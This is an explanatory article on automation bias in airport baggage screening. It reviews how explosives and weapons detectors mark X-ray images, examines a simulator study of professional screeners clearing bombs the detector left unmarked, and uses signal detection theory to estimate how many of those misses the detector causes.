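# Automated threat detection in baggage screening as evidence on omission errors

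## What does an automated threat detector show a screener, and what is an omission error?

Airport security staff X-ray passengers' cabin bags, and some metro systems X-ray bags at station entrances. An officer, the screener, looks at each image and decides whether to let the bag through or have it opened. At many airports, software called a detector also analyses the image and draws a frame around anything that may be a threat. The detector finds some bombs that people overlook, but it also fails to mark some bombs. Psychologists have studied what screeners do when a bag holds a bomb that the detector has not marked. A screener who clears the bag because the detector gave no alarm has made an omission error. Radiologists who read scans with marking software work in a similar way, so the baggage experiments are of some interest outside aviation.

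### The screening task

Laboratory versions of the task stay close to the real one. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 100 cabin baggage screeners from an international airport on a simulator and analysed the answers of 98. Each screener judged 384 images, each showing one bag or tray from two viewpoints about 90 degrees apart. Screeners had at most 15 seconds per image, a limit that many airports also apply, and clicked "OK" to clear the bag or "NOT OK" to report a threat. European rules limit continuous viewing to 20 minutes, followed by a break of at least ten minutes. A screener who used the full 15 seconds on every bag would get through 80 bags in a 20-minute session.

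Colour on the screen indicates material. EASA's *Assessment Report on the Relevance of the Existing Detection Requirements*, which staff of the Zurich research centre CASRA wrote for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in 2024, gives the usual scheme: light organic matter appears orange, dense inorganic matter blue, and anything in between, or overlapping objects, green. The two views compensate for the way a flat X-ray image compresses a full suitcase into a single plane. A knife pointing straight at the X-ray source can look like a small blob in one view and still look like a knife in the other.

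Screeners search for guns, knives and explosives, and the explosives come in two forms. An improvised explosive device (IED) is a complete bomb, with a power source, a trigger, a detonator and a charge, usually joined by wires. Well-trained screeners find IEDs fairly reliably because they have learned to recognise those parts, although a laptop or a kettle around the bomb can hide them. A bare explosive is the charge alone, and on the screen it often resembles a harmless organic lump. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) explains why it still counts as a threat: someone could join it to the other components after the checkpoint. (Schwaninger, a co-author of the simulator study, also chairs CASRA. A good deal of the published work on explosives detectors and screeners comes from this one group.)

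### What the red frames mark

The most common detector at checkpoints is the explosives detection system for cabin baggage, or EDSCB. It classifies material by density and effective atomic number, an average that reflects how strongly the elements in a substance interact with X-rays. According to EASA's report, common explosives have effective atomic numbers of roughly 6 to 9, and a typical system covers densities from 0.7 to 2.0 grams per cubic centimetre. Many ordinary materials fall within both ranges, including water, which has a density of 1.0 and an effective atomic number of about 7.4. Developers can draw finer boundaries, but explosives and household materials have such similar values that some false alarms are unavoidable.

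The software puts a red frame around any suspicious region it detects. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires detection regardless of the explosive's shape, position or orientation. It also requires an alarm when an item in the bag, such as a very dense object, prevents the machine from detecting explosives. An alarm can therefore mean that an item may be an explosive or that the X-rays could not examine part of the bag.

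An EDSCB is not designed to detect guns or knives, so it is working as intended when it puts no red frame on a bag with a pistol in it. The simulator study reproduced this by putting frames on 12 of its 16 bomb images and on none of the images with a gun or a knife. An image without a frame is at most evidence that the bag contains no explosives, and the screener has to search for everything else unaided.

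For multi-view machines that meet the European standard C2, Huegli and colleagues give hit rates of 75–90% and false alarm rates of 6–20%. C1 is the minimum standard, C2 machines may screen bags with laptops left inside, and C3 machines may screen bags with both laptops and liquids inside. The developer sets a threshold for how suspicious a region must be before the detector frames it, and lowering that threshold raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Designers usually prioritize avoiding misses and accept the false alarms.

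### Newer detectors and scanners

Detectors for guns and knives recognize them by shape. European rules use the term automated prohibited items detection, which the industry abbreviates as APIDS. Developers train these systems on X-ray images of particular objects, so a kind of threat that is missing from the training images may raise no alarm. Several suppliers told CASRA in interviews that their systems detect guns, knives and other sharp objects, and in many cases also ammunition, gun parts and tools. They reported detection rates above 80% for almost every category and often above 90%. False alarm rates ranged from nearly zero to 10%, with averages below 5%. EASA's report treats these figures as rough estimates because each supplier measured performance on its own set of objects.

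Newer scanners use computed tomography (CT), which takes X-ray measurements from many angles to build a three-dimensional image that the screener can rotate or view in slices. The images have noise and streaks around metal, and their resolution is lower than that of good flat images. But CT improves explosives detection because the software no longer has to separate overlapping materials. In 2021 airports and manufacturers told CASRA that CT could bring false alarms below 5%, at least in the near future.

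CT scanners are now common. In July 2025, the European Commission counted around 700 C3 machines in use or being installed at airports in 21 member states, according to Agence Europe's *Around 700 scanners in use or being installed at EU airports* (2025). Falconer's *Vienna Airport introduces next-generation CT scanners to streamline security experience* (2026) reports new scanners in all of that airport's terminals. In the United States, hundreds of airports have CT scanners, according to the headline of International Business Times' *TSA's CT Scanners Now Installed at Hundreds of US Airports in 2026* (2026).

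Approval of gun and knife detectors has been slower. The 2023 regulation created three standards for them. As of 28 July 2026, the public list of the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) included two developers at the first standard, SeeTrue (added in January) and Smiths Detection (added in April). Both systems run on CT scanners. Passenger Terminal Today reported that the Smiths approval extends to alarm-only screening, in which staff look only at images with an alarm, and that the Netherlands and Germany had approved the product earlier.

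Alarm-only screening is lawful in the EU because, for explosives detection equipment, the 2023 regulation requires either a screener to view each image or prohibited-items software to analyse it. Under alarm-only screening, nobody looks at a bag that triggers no alarm, so a bomb missed by both the detection equipment and the software passes the checkpoint without any human decision. An omission error requires a person who had the image on the screen and could have acted, so experiments on omission errors apply to checkpoints where screeners still view every bag.

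### What can happen on one image

Suppose the detector is an EDSCB and a screener views every image. If the bag holds an explosive, the software either frames it (a correct alarm) or leaves it unframed (a miss, which makes the explosive an unmarked threat). If the bag is harmless, the software either frames something in it (a false alarm) or adds nothing to the image (a correct silence). In a miscue, the bag holds a threat, but the only frame is on a harmless object elsewhere in the image. The screener can answer "OK" or "NOT OK" in every case.

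| Detector's result | Screener answers "OK" | Screener answers "NOT OK" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm | Screener overrules a true alarm; the explosive gets through | Bag goes to search |
| Miss | Explosive gets through; an omission error if the missing frame was the reason | Screener finds the explosive unaided |
| False alarm | Screener rightly overrules the alarm | Needless search; a commission error if the frame was the reason |
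| Correct silence | Bag rightly goes through | Needless search on the screener's own judgement |
| Miscue | Threat gets through | Bag goes to search, possibly on account of the wrong object |

Miscues are easy to overlook in performance figures because they are counted as successes for the detector if the only measure is whether a threat image produced an alarm. They also may not be rare for guns and knives. If the false alarm rate is 20% and false alarms are equally likely for all bags, about one in five bags with a knife would have a red frame around something harmless.

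The terms omission error and commission error come from research on airline cockpits. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied pilots who flew with automated aids. They described automation bias, in which people use an automated cue as a shortcut instead of checking for themselves. The bias produces omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no signal, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong signal. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this work in 2010 and connected the errors to attention, meaning how closely people keep checking the raw information when an aid is checking it too.

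At a checkpoint, an omission error is much more serious than a commission error because it can let a bomb onto an aircraft. A commission error delays the queue while a colleague opens the bag or tests it for traces of explosive.

In an omission error, a person fails to act *because* there was no signal, and a single image cannot show that this was the reason. Huegli and colleagues use the term for every unmarked bomb that a screener clears. Some of those screeners might have cleared the same bag without a detector, and finding out how many requires a comparison with the unaided baseline (performance on the same images without a detector).

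### How researchers measure it

The two basic measures are the hit rate, the share of threat images labeled as threats, and the false alarm rate, the share of harmless images labeled as threats. Researchers calculate both for the detector alone, the screener alone, and the screener working with the detector, so a hit rate of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing which of the three it describes.

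Either rate can look good by itself. A detector that framed every bag would have a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, therefore combines the two into a measure of ability and a measure of caution:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well someone tells threat images from harmless ones, and 0 means they do no better than guessing. The criterion measures how much evidence someone requires before answering "threat". It is 0 for someone who favors neither answer, positive for someone reluctant to answer "threat", and negative for someone quick to do so.

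CASRA simulated two detectors for an experiment with screeners. The first had a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%, close to those of the multi-view machines then in use. The second had rates of 60% and 5%. Their d′ values work out to 1.92 and 1.90, so they separate explosives from luggage about equally well. Their criteria are −0.12 and 0.70, so the second detector is in effect the first with a stricter threshold. It leaves 40% of explosives unmarked, compared with 14% for the first.

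Compliance is how often the screener answers "threat" when there is an alarm, and reliance is how often the screener answers "no threat" when there is no alarm. Joachim Meyer, who studied responses to warnings, separated the two in the early 2000s because he saw obeying an alarm and trusting the absence of one as different behaviours. Neither is good or bad in itself. A perfect screener would comply with every true alarm and no false one, and would have very low overall compliance at a real checkpoint because nearly all alarms there are false. Huegli and colleagues therefore also report the two measures separately for threat images and harmless images. For images with an unmarked bomb, reliance is the share of those bombs that screeners let through.

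The last measure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of the detector's alarms that are correct. It depends on the hit rate (H), the false alarm rate (F) and the prevalence (p), which is the share of images that contain a threat:

PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

### A thousand bags

Almost no passengers carry bombs, so the natural prevalence of explosives at a checkpoint is close to zero. Authorities deliberately raise it by sending staff through with simulated weapons and explosives as covert tests, and by using threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts stored images of threats into images of real bags. With both in place, prohibited articles of all kinds appear in about 2–4% of images, and explosives, nearly all simulated, appear in about 1–2%.

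The middle of that last range is 15 test explosives in 1,000 bags. At that rate, the detector with a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20% marks about 13 of the 15 explosives and 197 of the 985 other bags.

| | Red frame | No frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive in the bag | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| No explosive | 197 | 788 | 985 |
| Total | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

The PPV is 13 out of 210, or about 6%, so about 15 of every 16 red frames surround something harmless. Of the 790 bags without a frame, 788 (99.7%) contain no explosive. A screener who took the full 15 seconds over each bag would see an unmarked test explosive about once in six 20-minute sessions. A faster screener would see one somewhat more often because they would check more bags per session.

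A screener who trusts a blank image is almost always correct, and so is one who ignores a frame. But a screener who always did both would answer "OK" to all 1,000 bags, be right on 985 of them and miss every explosive. Plain accuracy is a poor measure of the detector for the same reason. This detector gives the right result on 801 bags in 1,000, while one that never framed anything would be right on 985.

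The detector is still informative. Before any analysis, the chance that a given bag holds an explosive is 1.5%. A red frame raises that chance fourfold, to about 6%, and the absence of a frame lowers it to about a quarter of one per cent. But both probabilities are small, and if the screener misses an explosive in an image without a frame, nobody else will catch it.

If the false alarm rate fell to 5%, as people in the industry expected of CT, and the hit rate stayed at 86%, there would be 49 false alarms instead of 197. The PPV would rise to about 21%, and screeners would have better reason to take a frame seriously. But there would still be two unmarked explosives, and they would be slightly harder to find because they would now be among 938 blank images. Only a higher hit rate would reduce their number.

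Experiments cannot copy these proportions, because each participant would then see almost no unmarked threats. In the simulator study, 16 of the 384 images held a bomb, a prevalence of 4.2%. The detector marked 12 of the 16 and raised 34 false alarms, for a PPV of 26%, four times that in the checkpoint example. It left four bombs unmarked among the 338 images without a frame, or about one in 85, compared with about one in 400 in the checkpoint example. Practice trials with feedback also showed the screeners beforehand how reliable the detector was. Huegli and colleagues note that omission errors occur mainly with detectors that seldom miss, because people stop expecting a miss. If they are right, screeners at a real checkpoint, who see unmarked explosives several times less often, have more reason to trust an image without a frame than the participants did.

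## How often do professional screeners miss bombs that the detector leaves unmarked?

In the simulator study, Huegli and colleagues found that professional screeners cleared 60% of unmarked bombs when the bomb was inside an electronic device lying in a tray, and 82% when the device lay inside a packed bag. No other experiment tests the question so directly on working screeners. The two percentages come from eight X-ray images, four for each. (The journal published the study online in 2022 and in print in 2023, so later papers cite it under either year.)

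### The design

The researchers wanted to advise airports on whether passengers could leave their electronics in their bags. This speeds up the queue because passengers unpack less and put fewer items on the belt, but a full bag is harder to read than a tray with one laptop in it. The team therefore randomly assigned screeners to one of three checkpoint setups. One group of 34 saw electronics in trays and had no detector, as was still the practice at some airports. The other 64 screeners had a detector and saw the electronics either in trays, as at most airports, or inside bags, as at the most modern ones. No group screened bags containing electronics without a detector, so there is no unaided result to compare with the 82% figure.

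The researchers built eight IEDs, eight guns and eight knives into electronic devices, each once into a laptop and once into an everyday appliance such as a kettle or a conference speakerphone. That made the test's 48 threat images, 16 of them with an IED. Another 48 images showed harmless devices, and the remaining 288 contained no electronics. Passengers normally unpack their electronics, so images of devices inside bags are rare, and three X-ray experts had to record them for the test. Most of the other images came from a pool of about 2,000 that a European airport had recorded during ordinary screening.

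Huegli and colleagues note that screeners with similar detectors found more IEDs in earlier experiments. They attribute the difference to the devices, which hid the bombs' components.

The 98 screeners were 28 years old on average, and 90 were men. About half had more than a year's experience. Before the test, the researchers gave them 56 practice images and told them the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate. During the test, they got no feedback on whether their answers were right.

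The detector was a simulation. The X-ray experts drew its 12 correct frames and 34 false ones by hand, which gave it a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 9% (34 of the 368 images without a bomb). The paper gives the detector's accuracy as 83% in one place and 90% in another. The detector was right on 346 of 384 images, or 90%. The 83% matches the average of the 75% hit rate and the 91% of bomb-free images it correctly left unmarked. That average would equal the accuracy only if half of all images contained a bomb.

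### What the screeners answered

The table shows how often screeners in the two detector groups clicked "NOT OK" on each kind of image. The miss rate for unmarked bombs is 100% minus the rate in the second row.

| Image | Electronics in trays | Electronics in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb with a frame (12 images) | 58% | 46% |
| Bomb without a frame (4 images) | 40% | 18% |
| Harmless, with a frame (34 images) | 13% | 8% |
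| Harmless, without a frame (302 images) | 9% | 3% |

In these images, screeners missed unmarked bombs much more often in bags than in trays, and the difference is statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals for the miss rates are 76% to 89% in bags and 54% to 66% in trays.

Screeners also overruled 42% of correct alarms in trays and 54% in bags. The detector marked 12 of the 16 bombs, so these dismissals led to more misses than its failures to raise an alarm. The average screener in the tray group missed about 7.4 bombs, of which 5.0 were marked and 2.4 unmarked. In the bag group, the average was about 9.8, with 6.5 marked and 3.3 unmarked. Both groups missed more bombs than the detector would have missed alone. Huegli and colleagues advise airports to search every bag that raises an alarm, which would catch the marked bombs, but screeners would still have to find the unmarked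 ones themselves.

The detector did help the tray group, which found significantly more bombs than the screeners who saw trays without a detector. The bag group found a smaller share. The researchers report these hit rates only in a chart, but the percentages in the table imply that the tray group found about 54% of all bombs and the bag group about 39%.

False alarms followed the same pattern. With electronics in trays, the detector nearly doubled the share of harmless images that screeners reported as threats. The overall rate again appears only in a chart, but from the table it works out to about 9% for trays, which would put the unaided group near 5%, and to between 3% and 4% for bags. Screeners in the tray group thus sent about 32 harmless images each to search. Someone who had obeyed every frame would have sent 34 and found 12 bombs instead of 8.6. The comparison is a little unfair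 to the screeners, because they were also looking for guns and knives and must have raised some of their false alarms that way.

Screeners were good at finding guns and knives, which the detector never framed. Guns were the easiest threats to find, and screeners found knives more often than bombs. Huegli and colleagues saw no sign that the detector drew attention away from either guns or knives. Screeners found knives more often in bags than in trays, which surprised the researchers, though the effect was very small.

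### Laptops, speed and trust

Screeners cleared 83% of the unmarked bombs in laptops and 60% of those in kettles, speakerphones and similar appliances. The gap did not differ reliably between trays and bags. It is weak evidence that airports should take special care with laptops, because each group saw only two unmarked bombs of each kind and a single well-hidden bomb could account for much of the difference. Over all 16 bombs, the type of device made no significant difference. The detector had framed six of the eight bombs in each type, so screeners must have accepted the correct frames on laptops somewhat more often to make the totals level. Huegli and colleagues used the totals to question whether laptops need separate screening at all.

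The paper gives conflicting accounts of response times. In the results section, the researchers report that screeners took longer over harmless images when electronics were in bags. In the discussion, they report no such slowdown and use this to reassure airports about queues. The test statistics partly support both accounts. The three groups did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.11), but the differences between them varied with what the image contained. Other findings are clearer. The detector did not change screeners' speed when electronics were in trays, and screeners took longer to find bombs in laptops in bags than in trays. They were fastest on guns and slowest on bombs, so haste does not explain why they missed so many bombs.

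The unchanged speed in trays is weak evidence that screeners kept searching, because they should have got through unframed images faster if they had stopped looking. The researchers did not track eye movements, so we cannot tell whether a screener who cleared an unmarked bomb had looked at it and judged it harmless or had never looked at it closely. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes an eye-tracking test with the newer gun and knife detectors, but the centre was still analysing the data in June 2025.

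After the test, 59 screeners in the detector groups completed a standard questionnaire about trust in automation, rating 12 statements such as "The system is reliable" from 1 to 7. Their scores did not correlate significantly with reliance (0.20 for unmarked bombs) or compliance (−0.22 for correctly marked bombs). With 59 people, only correlations of about 0.26 or more would be significant, so the study may have been too small to detect a modest link. But a checkpoint manager could not have used the questionnaire to pick out the screeners who would clear an unmarked bomb.

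Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners relied on rules of thumb because they could not tell when the detector was wrong. One such rule, familiar from other alarm experiments, is probability matching, in which people agree with about the same share of alarms as they believe to be correct. The tray group fits this pattern closely, since it agreed with about 25% of all frames and 26% were correct. However, the bag group agreed with only 18%, and neither group chose its alarms at random.

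### Over-reliance or reluctance?

Huegli and colleagues attribute the misses on unmarked bombs to screeners relying too much on the detector, and more so as the task gets harder. A screener can notice that the detector has missed an easily visible threat, but when the threat is hard to see, the screener has no evidence that the detector is wrong and goes along with it. The researchers had predicted this pattern, and they cite experiments on other tasks in which people also made more omission errors when the work was more complex or they had more to do at once.

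The researchers do not think the screeners were careless. The table shows that the screeners' answers depended on the content of the image as well as on the detector's frame. They rejected 87% of false alarms in trays and 92% in bags, far higher shares than for correct alarms. When there was no frame, they reported bombs more than four times as often as harmless images in trays, and six times as often in bags. The researchers call the effect of the many false alarms a moderate rather than an extreme cry-wolf effect.

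Their account has a difficulty, which lies in the definition of reliance. Reliance counts every "OK" on an unframed image, whatever the reason for it. The bag group was less willing to click "NOT OK" on all four kinds of image, including the framed ones. Signal detection theory can separate that kind of caution from ability, and the paper does not apply it, but the published percentages are enough for a rough calculation:

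| | d′, trays | d′, bags | Criterion, trays | Criterion, bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images without a frame | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Images with a frame | 1.33 | 1.30 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

Both groups told bombs from harmless images about equally well, but the bag group had a much higher criterion, meaning it needed more evidence before reporting a threat. Much of the rise from 60% to 82% may therefore be a general reluctance to report anything in a cluttered bag, which a group screening bags without a detector might also have shown. The researchers' reading has some support too. When a frame appeared, the criterion dropped by 0.65 in the bag group and by 0.34 in the tray group, as one would expect if people relied on the frame more when the image was hard.

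These numbers are rough because they come from rounded group averages and the two groups saw different harmless images. The tray group saw 144 harmless trays and 192 harmless bags, while the bag group saw 144 harmless bags and 192 harmless trays. That difference in mix could explain part of the difference in false alarms.

### Was it reasonable to trust the silence?

Huegli and colleagues argue that the screeners' reliance was rational, because the detector's silence was right on almost 99% of the unframed images.

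All 34 false alarms were among the 48 harmless images that showed an electronic device, and none were among the 288 without one. When a screener could see that a device held no gun or knife, the frame was almost no help in judging whether it held a bomb. The detector marked 75% of the devices with a bomb and 71% of the harmless ones, so 12 of the 46 framed devices (26%) held a bomb, as did 4 of the 18 unframed ones (22%).

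Nobody told the screeners that bombs appeared only in images with electronics, and they may not have worked it out in an hour. A frame on a laptop gave them almost no information, so some of what looks like a cry-wolf effect could be sound judgement about a poor signal. Trusting a missing frame on a laptop was riskier than the 99% figure suggests, because that figure is high mainly due to images without electronics, which never held a threat in this experiment. A screener who had noticed the pattern should have suspected every device, framed or not. The low hit rates suggest that few screeners did, or that they looked and still could not see the bomb.

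### How far the numbers reach

Each screener saw four unmarked bombs, so an individual's miss rate could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The two detector groups together made 256 decisions about unmarked bombs. The confidence intervals describe only how precisely the study measured these people on these eight images. The same people might have done quite differently on eight other bombs, because the devices were as different as a kettle and a laptop.

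The paper also gives no rule for how the experts chose the four bombs to leave unframed. A real detector misses an explosive because of its material, such as a density outside the range the software looks for, which may have nothing to do with how visible the bomb is to a person. The 60% and 82% are too high as estimates for a real machine if the experts tended to leave unmarked the bombs that were hardest to spot, and too low if they tended to leave the easiest.

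The figures also come from one airport and one country's training. The same group has since run a larger test, designed to study miscues and reported in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025). Each screener saw 64 bombs, and the detector, which was of the same kind and had a hit rate of 75%, left 16 unmarked. The screeners were older, at 41 on average, and more of them were women, but the test shares the weakness that experts placed the frames by hand. According to the 2025 paper, the question still matters in practice because some countries let screeners resolve alarms on the screen, since sending every alarmed bag to a search slows the checkpoint.

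Threats of all kinds made up 12.5% of the images, well above the rate at real checkpoints. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, as *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes for both mammography and baggage screening, so the study probably understates how often a screener at work would miss a comparable bomb. The choice of bombs has the opposite effect, because finding an IED inside a working laptop is about as hard as the screener's task gets. People who know an object well enough to find it unaided have less need of the detector's frame. Huegli (2021), in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, reports from an earlier experiment that a detector's benefit depends on how well screeners perform without it.

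## How many of those misses does the detector cause?

Missing an unmarked bomb is an omission error only if the screener would have found it without the detector. The 60% and 82% miss rates in the simulator study include both these errors and misses that would have happened anyway.

Nobody can observe how one person would judge the same bag both with and without a detector, because a screener who has already judged an image cannot come to it fresh. Researchers instead give the same images to comparable people with and without a detector, and subtract the miss rate without it from the miss rate with it. Any unmarked bombs that the detector may have helped people find, for example by sparing them effort on other bags, reduce this difference. If such gains are rare, the difference is the share of unmarked bombs that screeners missed because of the detector.

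### Electronics in trays

The simulator study includes this comparison for trays, because 34 screeners judged the same bombs without a detector. The group with a detector found 53.5% of all bombs (0.75 × 58% + 0.25 × 40%). The group without one found significantly fewer, so it missed more than 46.5%.

If the four unframed bombs were about as hard to see as the other twelve, unaided screeners would have missed more than 46.5% of them too. Screeners with the detector missed 60%, so the detector added at most 13.5 percentage points. That is at most about 0.5 of the 2.4 unframed bombs that the average screener with the detector cleared, so more than three quarters of these misses would have happened without it.

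The true figure is probably well below 14 points. At 14 points, screeners using the detector would have found, on average, 0.54 fewer of the four unframed bombs and 0.54 more of the twelve framed ones, so they would have tied with the unaided group. In fact they did significantly better. Judging by the spread of the detector group's other scores, a study of this size needed a gap of seven or eight points between the groups to reach significance. That would put the unaided hit rate at 46% or lower and the drop in hit rate when the detector failed to frame a bomb at about six points or less, which is too small to distinguish from zero with only four images.

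### Electronics in bags

The 82% figure has no such control. Huegli and colleagues conclude that the detector improved bomb detection only when electronics were screened separately, but the bag group also had harder images than the unaided screeners. Earlier experiments without detectors had found that threats in electronic devices are harder to spot inside a packed bag. The detector may well have helped the bag group a good deal, but the study could not have shown it.

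We can still estimate a rough upper limit. The bag group found 46% of the framed bombs, and a correct frame is unlikely to make anyone less willing to report a bomb. Unaided screeners would therefore probably have found no more than 46% of bombs in bags, and missed at least 54%. On the same assumption of average difficulty, the absence of a frame accounts for at most 28 points of the 82% miss rate. The lower limit is zero, if unaided screeners would also have found only 18% of the bombs that the detector missed.

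### Bombs that are hard for both

Both ceilings depend on the unframed bombs being of average difficulty, which the study doesn't guarantee. For example, eight of the 16 bombs could be easy and eight hard, with unaided screeners finding 70% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. If the experts left four hard bombs unframed, unaided screeners would miss 80% of them, and a miss rate of 60% with the detector would be an improvement. If they left four easy ones unframed, unaided screeners would miss 30%, and the detector would have doubled the misses. If they left two of each unframed, the detector would have added five percentage points to the miss rate, and the published numbers are compatible with all three cases.

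The same problem arises with real machines. An EDSCB responds to material, while a screener looks for wires, batteries and familiar shapes, so the machine might miss a complete IED with an unusual charge even though a trained person could easily recognise it. Huegli and colleagues note that current detectors miss some IEDs that only visual inspection can catch. But a dense laptop hides its contents from both the machine and the screener, and a thin sheet of explosive is hard for either to detect. Detectors for guns and knives learn shapes from X-ray images and, like people, have difficulty with a knife seen end-on, so their misses probably overlap with human misses more than an explosives detector's do.

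When difficulty overlaps like this, the raw miss rate on unmarked threats overstates how many of those misses the detector causes. An experiment can avoid this by rotating the frames, so that each bomb serves as its own control, appearing framed to some screeners, unframed to others, and without any detector to the rest. In the simulator study, the same four bombs seem to have been unframed for everyone in a group.

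### What a perfect user would do

A screener who used the detector perfectly would still miss more unmarked threats than they would alone, so even with a proper control, an added miss doesn't prove that the screener did anything wrong.

The reasoning comes from signal detection theory. Suppose each image gives the screener some amount of suspicion. Harmless images average 0, threat images average 1.5, and both vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 1.5. The screener answers "threat" whenever suspicion exceeds a cut-off. With the cut-off at 1.0, they report 69% of threats and 16% of harmless images. (If 16 images in 384 hold a bomb, 1.0 is the best cut-off for someone who regards a missed bomb as about 16 times as bad as a needless search.)

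Now add a detector with a hit rate H of 75% and a false alarm rate F of 9%, as in the simulator study. It is silent on 25% of bombs and 91% of other images. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.25/0.91 = 0.275, which means that it cuts the odds of a bomb to a little over a quarter of what they were. The formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement on ideal aided decisions, convert this into a new cut-off:

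rise in cut-off after silence = −ln[(1 − H)/(1 − F)] / d′ = 1.29/1.5 = 0.86

At a cut-off of 1.86, the screener reports 36% of unmarked threats, down from 69% without the detector, and 3% of unmarked harmless images. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.09 = 8.3, which lowers the cut-off by 1.41 from its unaided level. The screener then reports 97% of marked threats and 66% of marked harmless images. Overall, the detector raises hits from 69% to 82% and reduces false alarms from 16% to about 9%.

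Of every 100 threats, the detector leaves 25 unmarked. The perfect user finds nine of these but would have found 17 without the detector, so the detector causes eight misses. Among the 75 marked threats, it helps the user find 21 more. The eight misses are omission errors in the full causal sense, but the user inspected every image as carefully as before, and any other response to an unmarked image would do worse at the stated costs.

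Prevalence cancels out of the formula because the rarity of bombs already sets the starting cut-off. The detector's silence should move that cut-off by the same amount whether bombs are common or rare. In the simulator study the detector was right on 99% of the images it left unframed, but that figure depends on prevalence, so it is a poor guide to how far silence should have moved the cut-off. About 96% of all the images held no bomb, so a detector that framed images at random would have been right on about 96% of those it left unframed.

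The calculation assumes that, once we know whether the bag holds a threat, the screener's suspicion is unrelated to the detector's result. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) makes the same assumption in calculating the maximum benefit of a yes-or-no aid. If the detector tends to miss the bombs that people also find hard to see, the absence of an alarm gives the screener less new information. It should then move the cut-off less, and the detector brings less benefit. Meyer and Kuchar also assume that an alarm doesn't change the person's ability to see the threat, and that suspicion varies equally for threats and harmless images. On real X-ray images, it seems to vary considerably more for threats.

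The most a person can gain is often small. Meyer and Kuchar approximate the best combined sensitivity as

d′ combined = √(d′h² + d′a² − 0.3 × d′h × d′a)

where h is the human and a is the aid. Two equal partners with d′ of 1 reach at most about 1.3. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person a d′ of 1, the pair reaches 2.06, so the person contributes almost nothing. The detector in the worked example has a d′ of 2.0, and the formula gives the pair about 2.3.

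### The same misses from good and bad use

People rarely behave like the perfect user. Meyer and Kuchar review many experiments in which people moved their cut-offs in the right direction but too little, which is called sluggish beta. Some people may also follow the aid on some images and ignore it on others. The table shows the results of several ways of using the aid, for the screener and detector in the worked example and under the same assumptions.

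| Use of the detector | Marked threats found | Unmarked threats found | All threats found | Harmless images reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 69% | 69% | 69% | 16% |
| Cut-off moves half the ideal distance | 89% | 53% | 80% | 10% |
| Cut-off moves the ideal distance | 97% | 36% | 82% | 9% |
| Follows the detector on a random half of images | 85% | 35% | 72% | 12% |
| Always follows the detector | 100% | 0% | 75% | 9% |

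The perfect user and the person who follows the detector at random on half the images miss almost the same share of unmarked threats, but the perfect user finds 82% of all threats and the other person finds 72%. A high miss rate on unmarked threats is therefore not evidence of poor use unless we also know how people responded to the alarms. The cautious user, who moves only half the ideal distance, has an overall hit rate two points lower than the perfect user's and a false alarm rate one point higher, but finds 17 points more of the unmarked threats. A checkpoint manager worried about a type of bomb that the detector always misses might reasonably prefer the cautious approach.

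### How people compare with the models

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how far real people fall short. They ran three experiments with 113 young adults from Flinders University. Participants judged whether an image of random dots was mostly orange or mostly blue, when the true mix was 52 to 48. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that they knew was right 93% of the time, and got feedback after every answer. The researchers then used each person's unaided sensitivity to calculate how well seven rules for combining the person's judgement with the aid's would perform.

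| Rule for combining person and aid | Predicted d′ minus observed d′, range over three experiments |
|---|---|
| Average both strengths of evidence, giving more weight to the more sensitive partner | +0.97 to +1.06 |
| Average both strengths of evidence equally | +0.88 to +0.97 |
| Move the cut-off by the ideal amount after each answer from the aid | +0.65 to +0.75 |
| Answer "yes" if either partner would | +0.40 to +0.52 |
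| Always follow the more sensitive partner | +0.24 to +0.37 |
| Follow the aid with a probability equal to its accuracy, 93% | +0.08 to +0.16 |
| Settle disagreements by coin flip | −0.23 to −0.31 |

The aid helped, raising d′ by about half a point. But people would have done better by always following its answer. With the aid, they had hit rates of about 90% and false alarm rates of about 10%, while the aid alone would have had rates of 93% and 7%. Showing the strength of the aid's evidence helped no more than showing only its answer, and awarding points for accuracy made no clear difference either.

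Following the aid 93% of the time was the rule that came closest to people's overall performance, but it did not describe their behaviour, because they leaned far less heavily towards the aid's answers. Their cut-offs after a "yes" and after a "no" differed by about 1.3, roughly half the ideal 2.6 to 2.8. After a "no", they required less evidence to overrule the aid than an ideal user would. Such a person makes fewer omission errors than an ideal user on threats the aid misses, but also rejects too many correct alarms.

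Baggage screening requires people to search, unlike the random-dot task. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) repeated the exercise with coloured X-ray images of bags, some of which held a knife. Participants worked with and without an aid that was again right 93% of the time and gave its verdict as text. Three experiments varied when the verdict appeared, how certain participants could be of what they were looking for, and how often a knife was present. Performance stayed much the same across these changes. It was closest to the prediction of the worst-performing model tested, in which a person defers to the aid half the time, and well below the results with dots.

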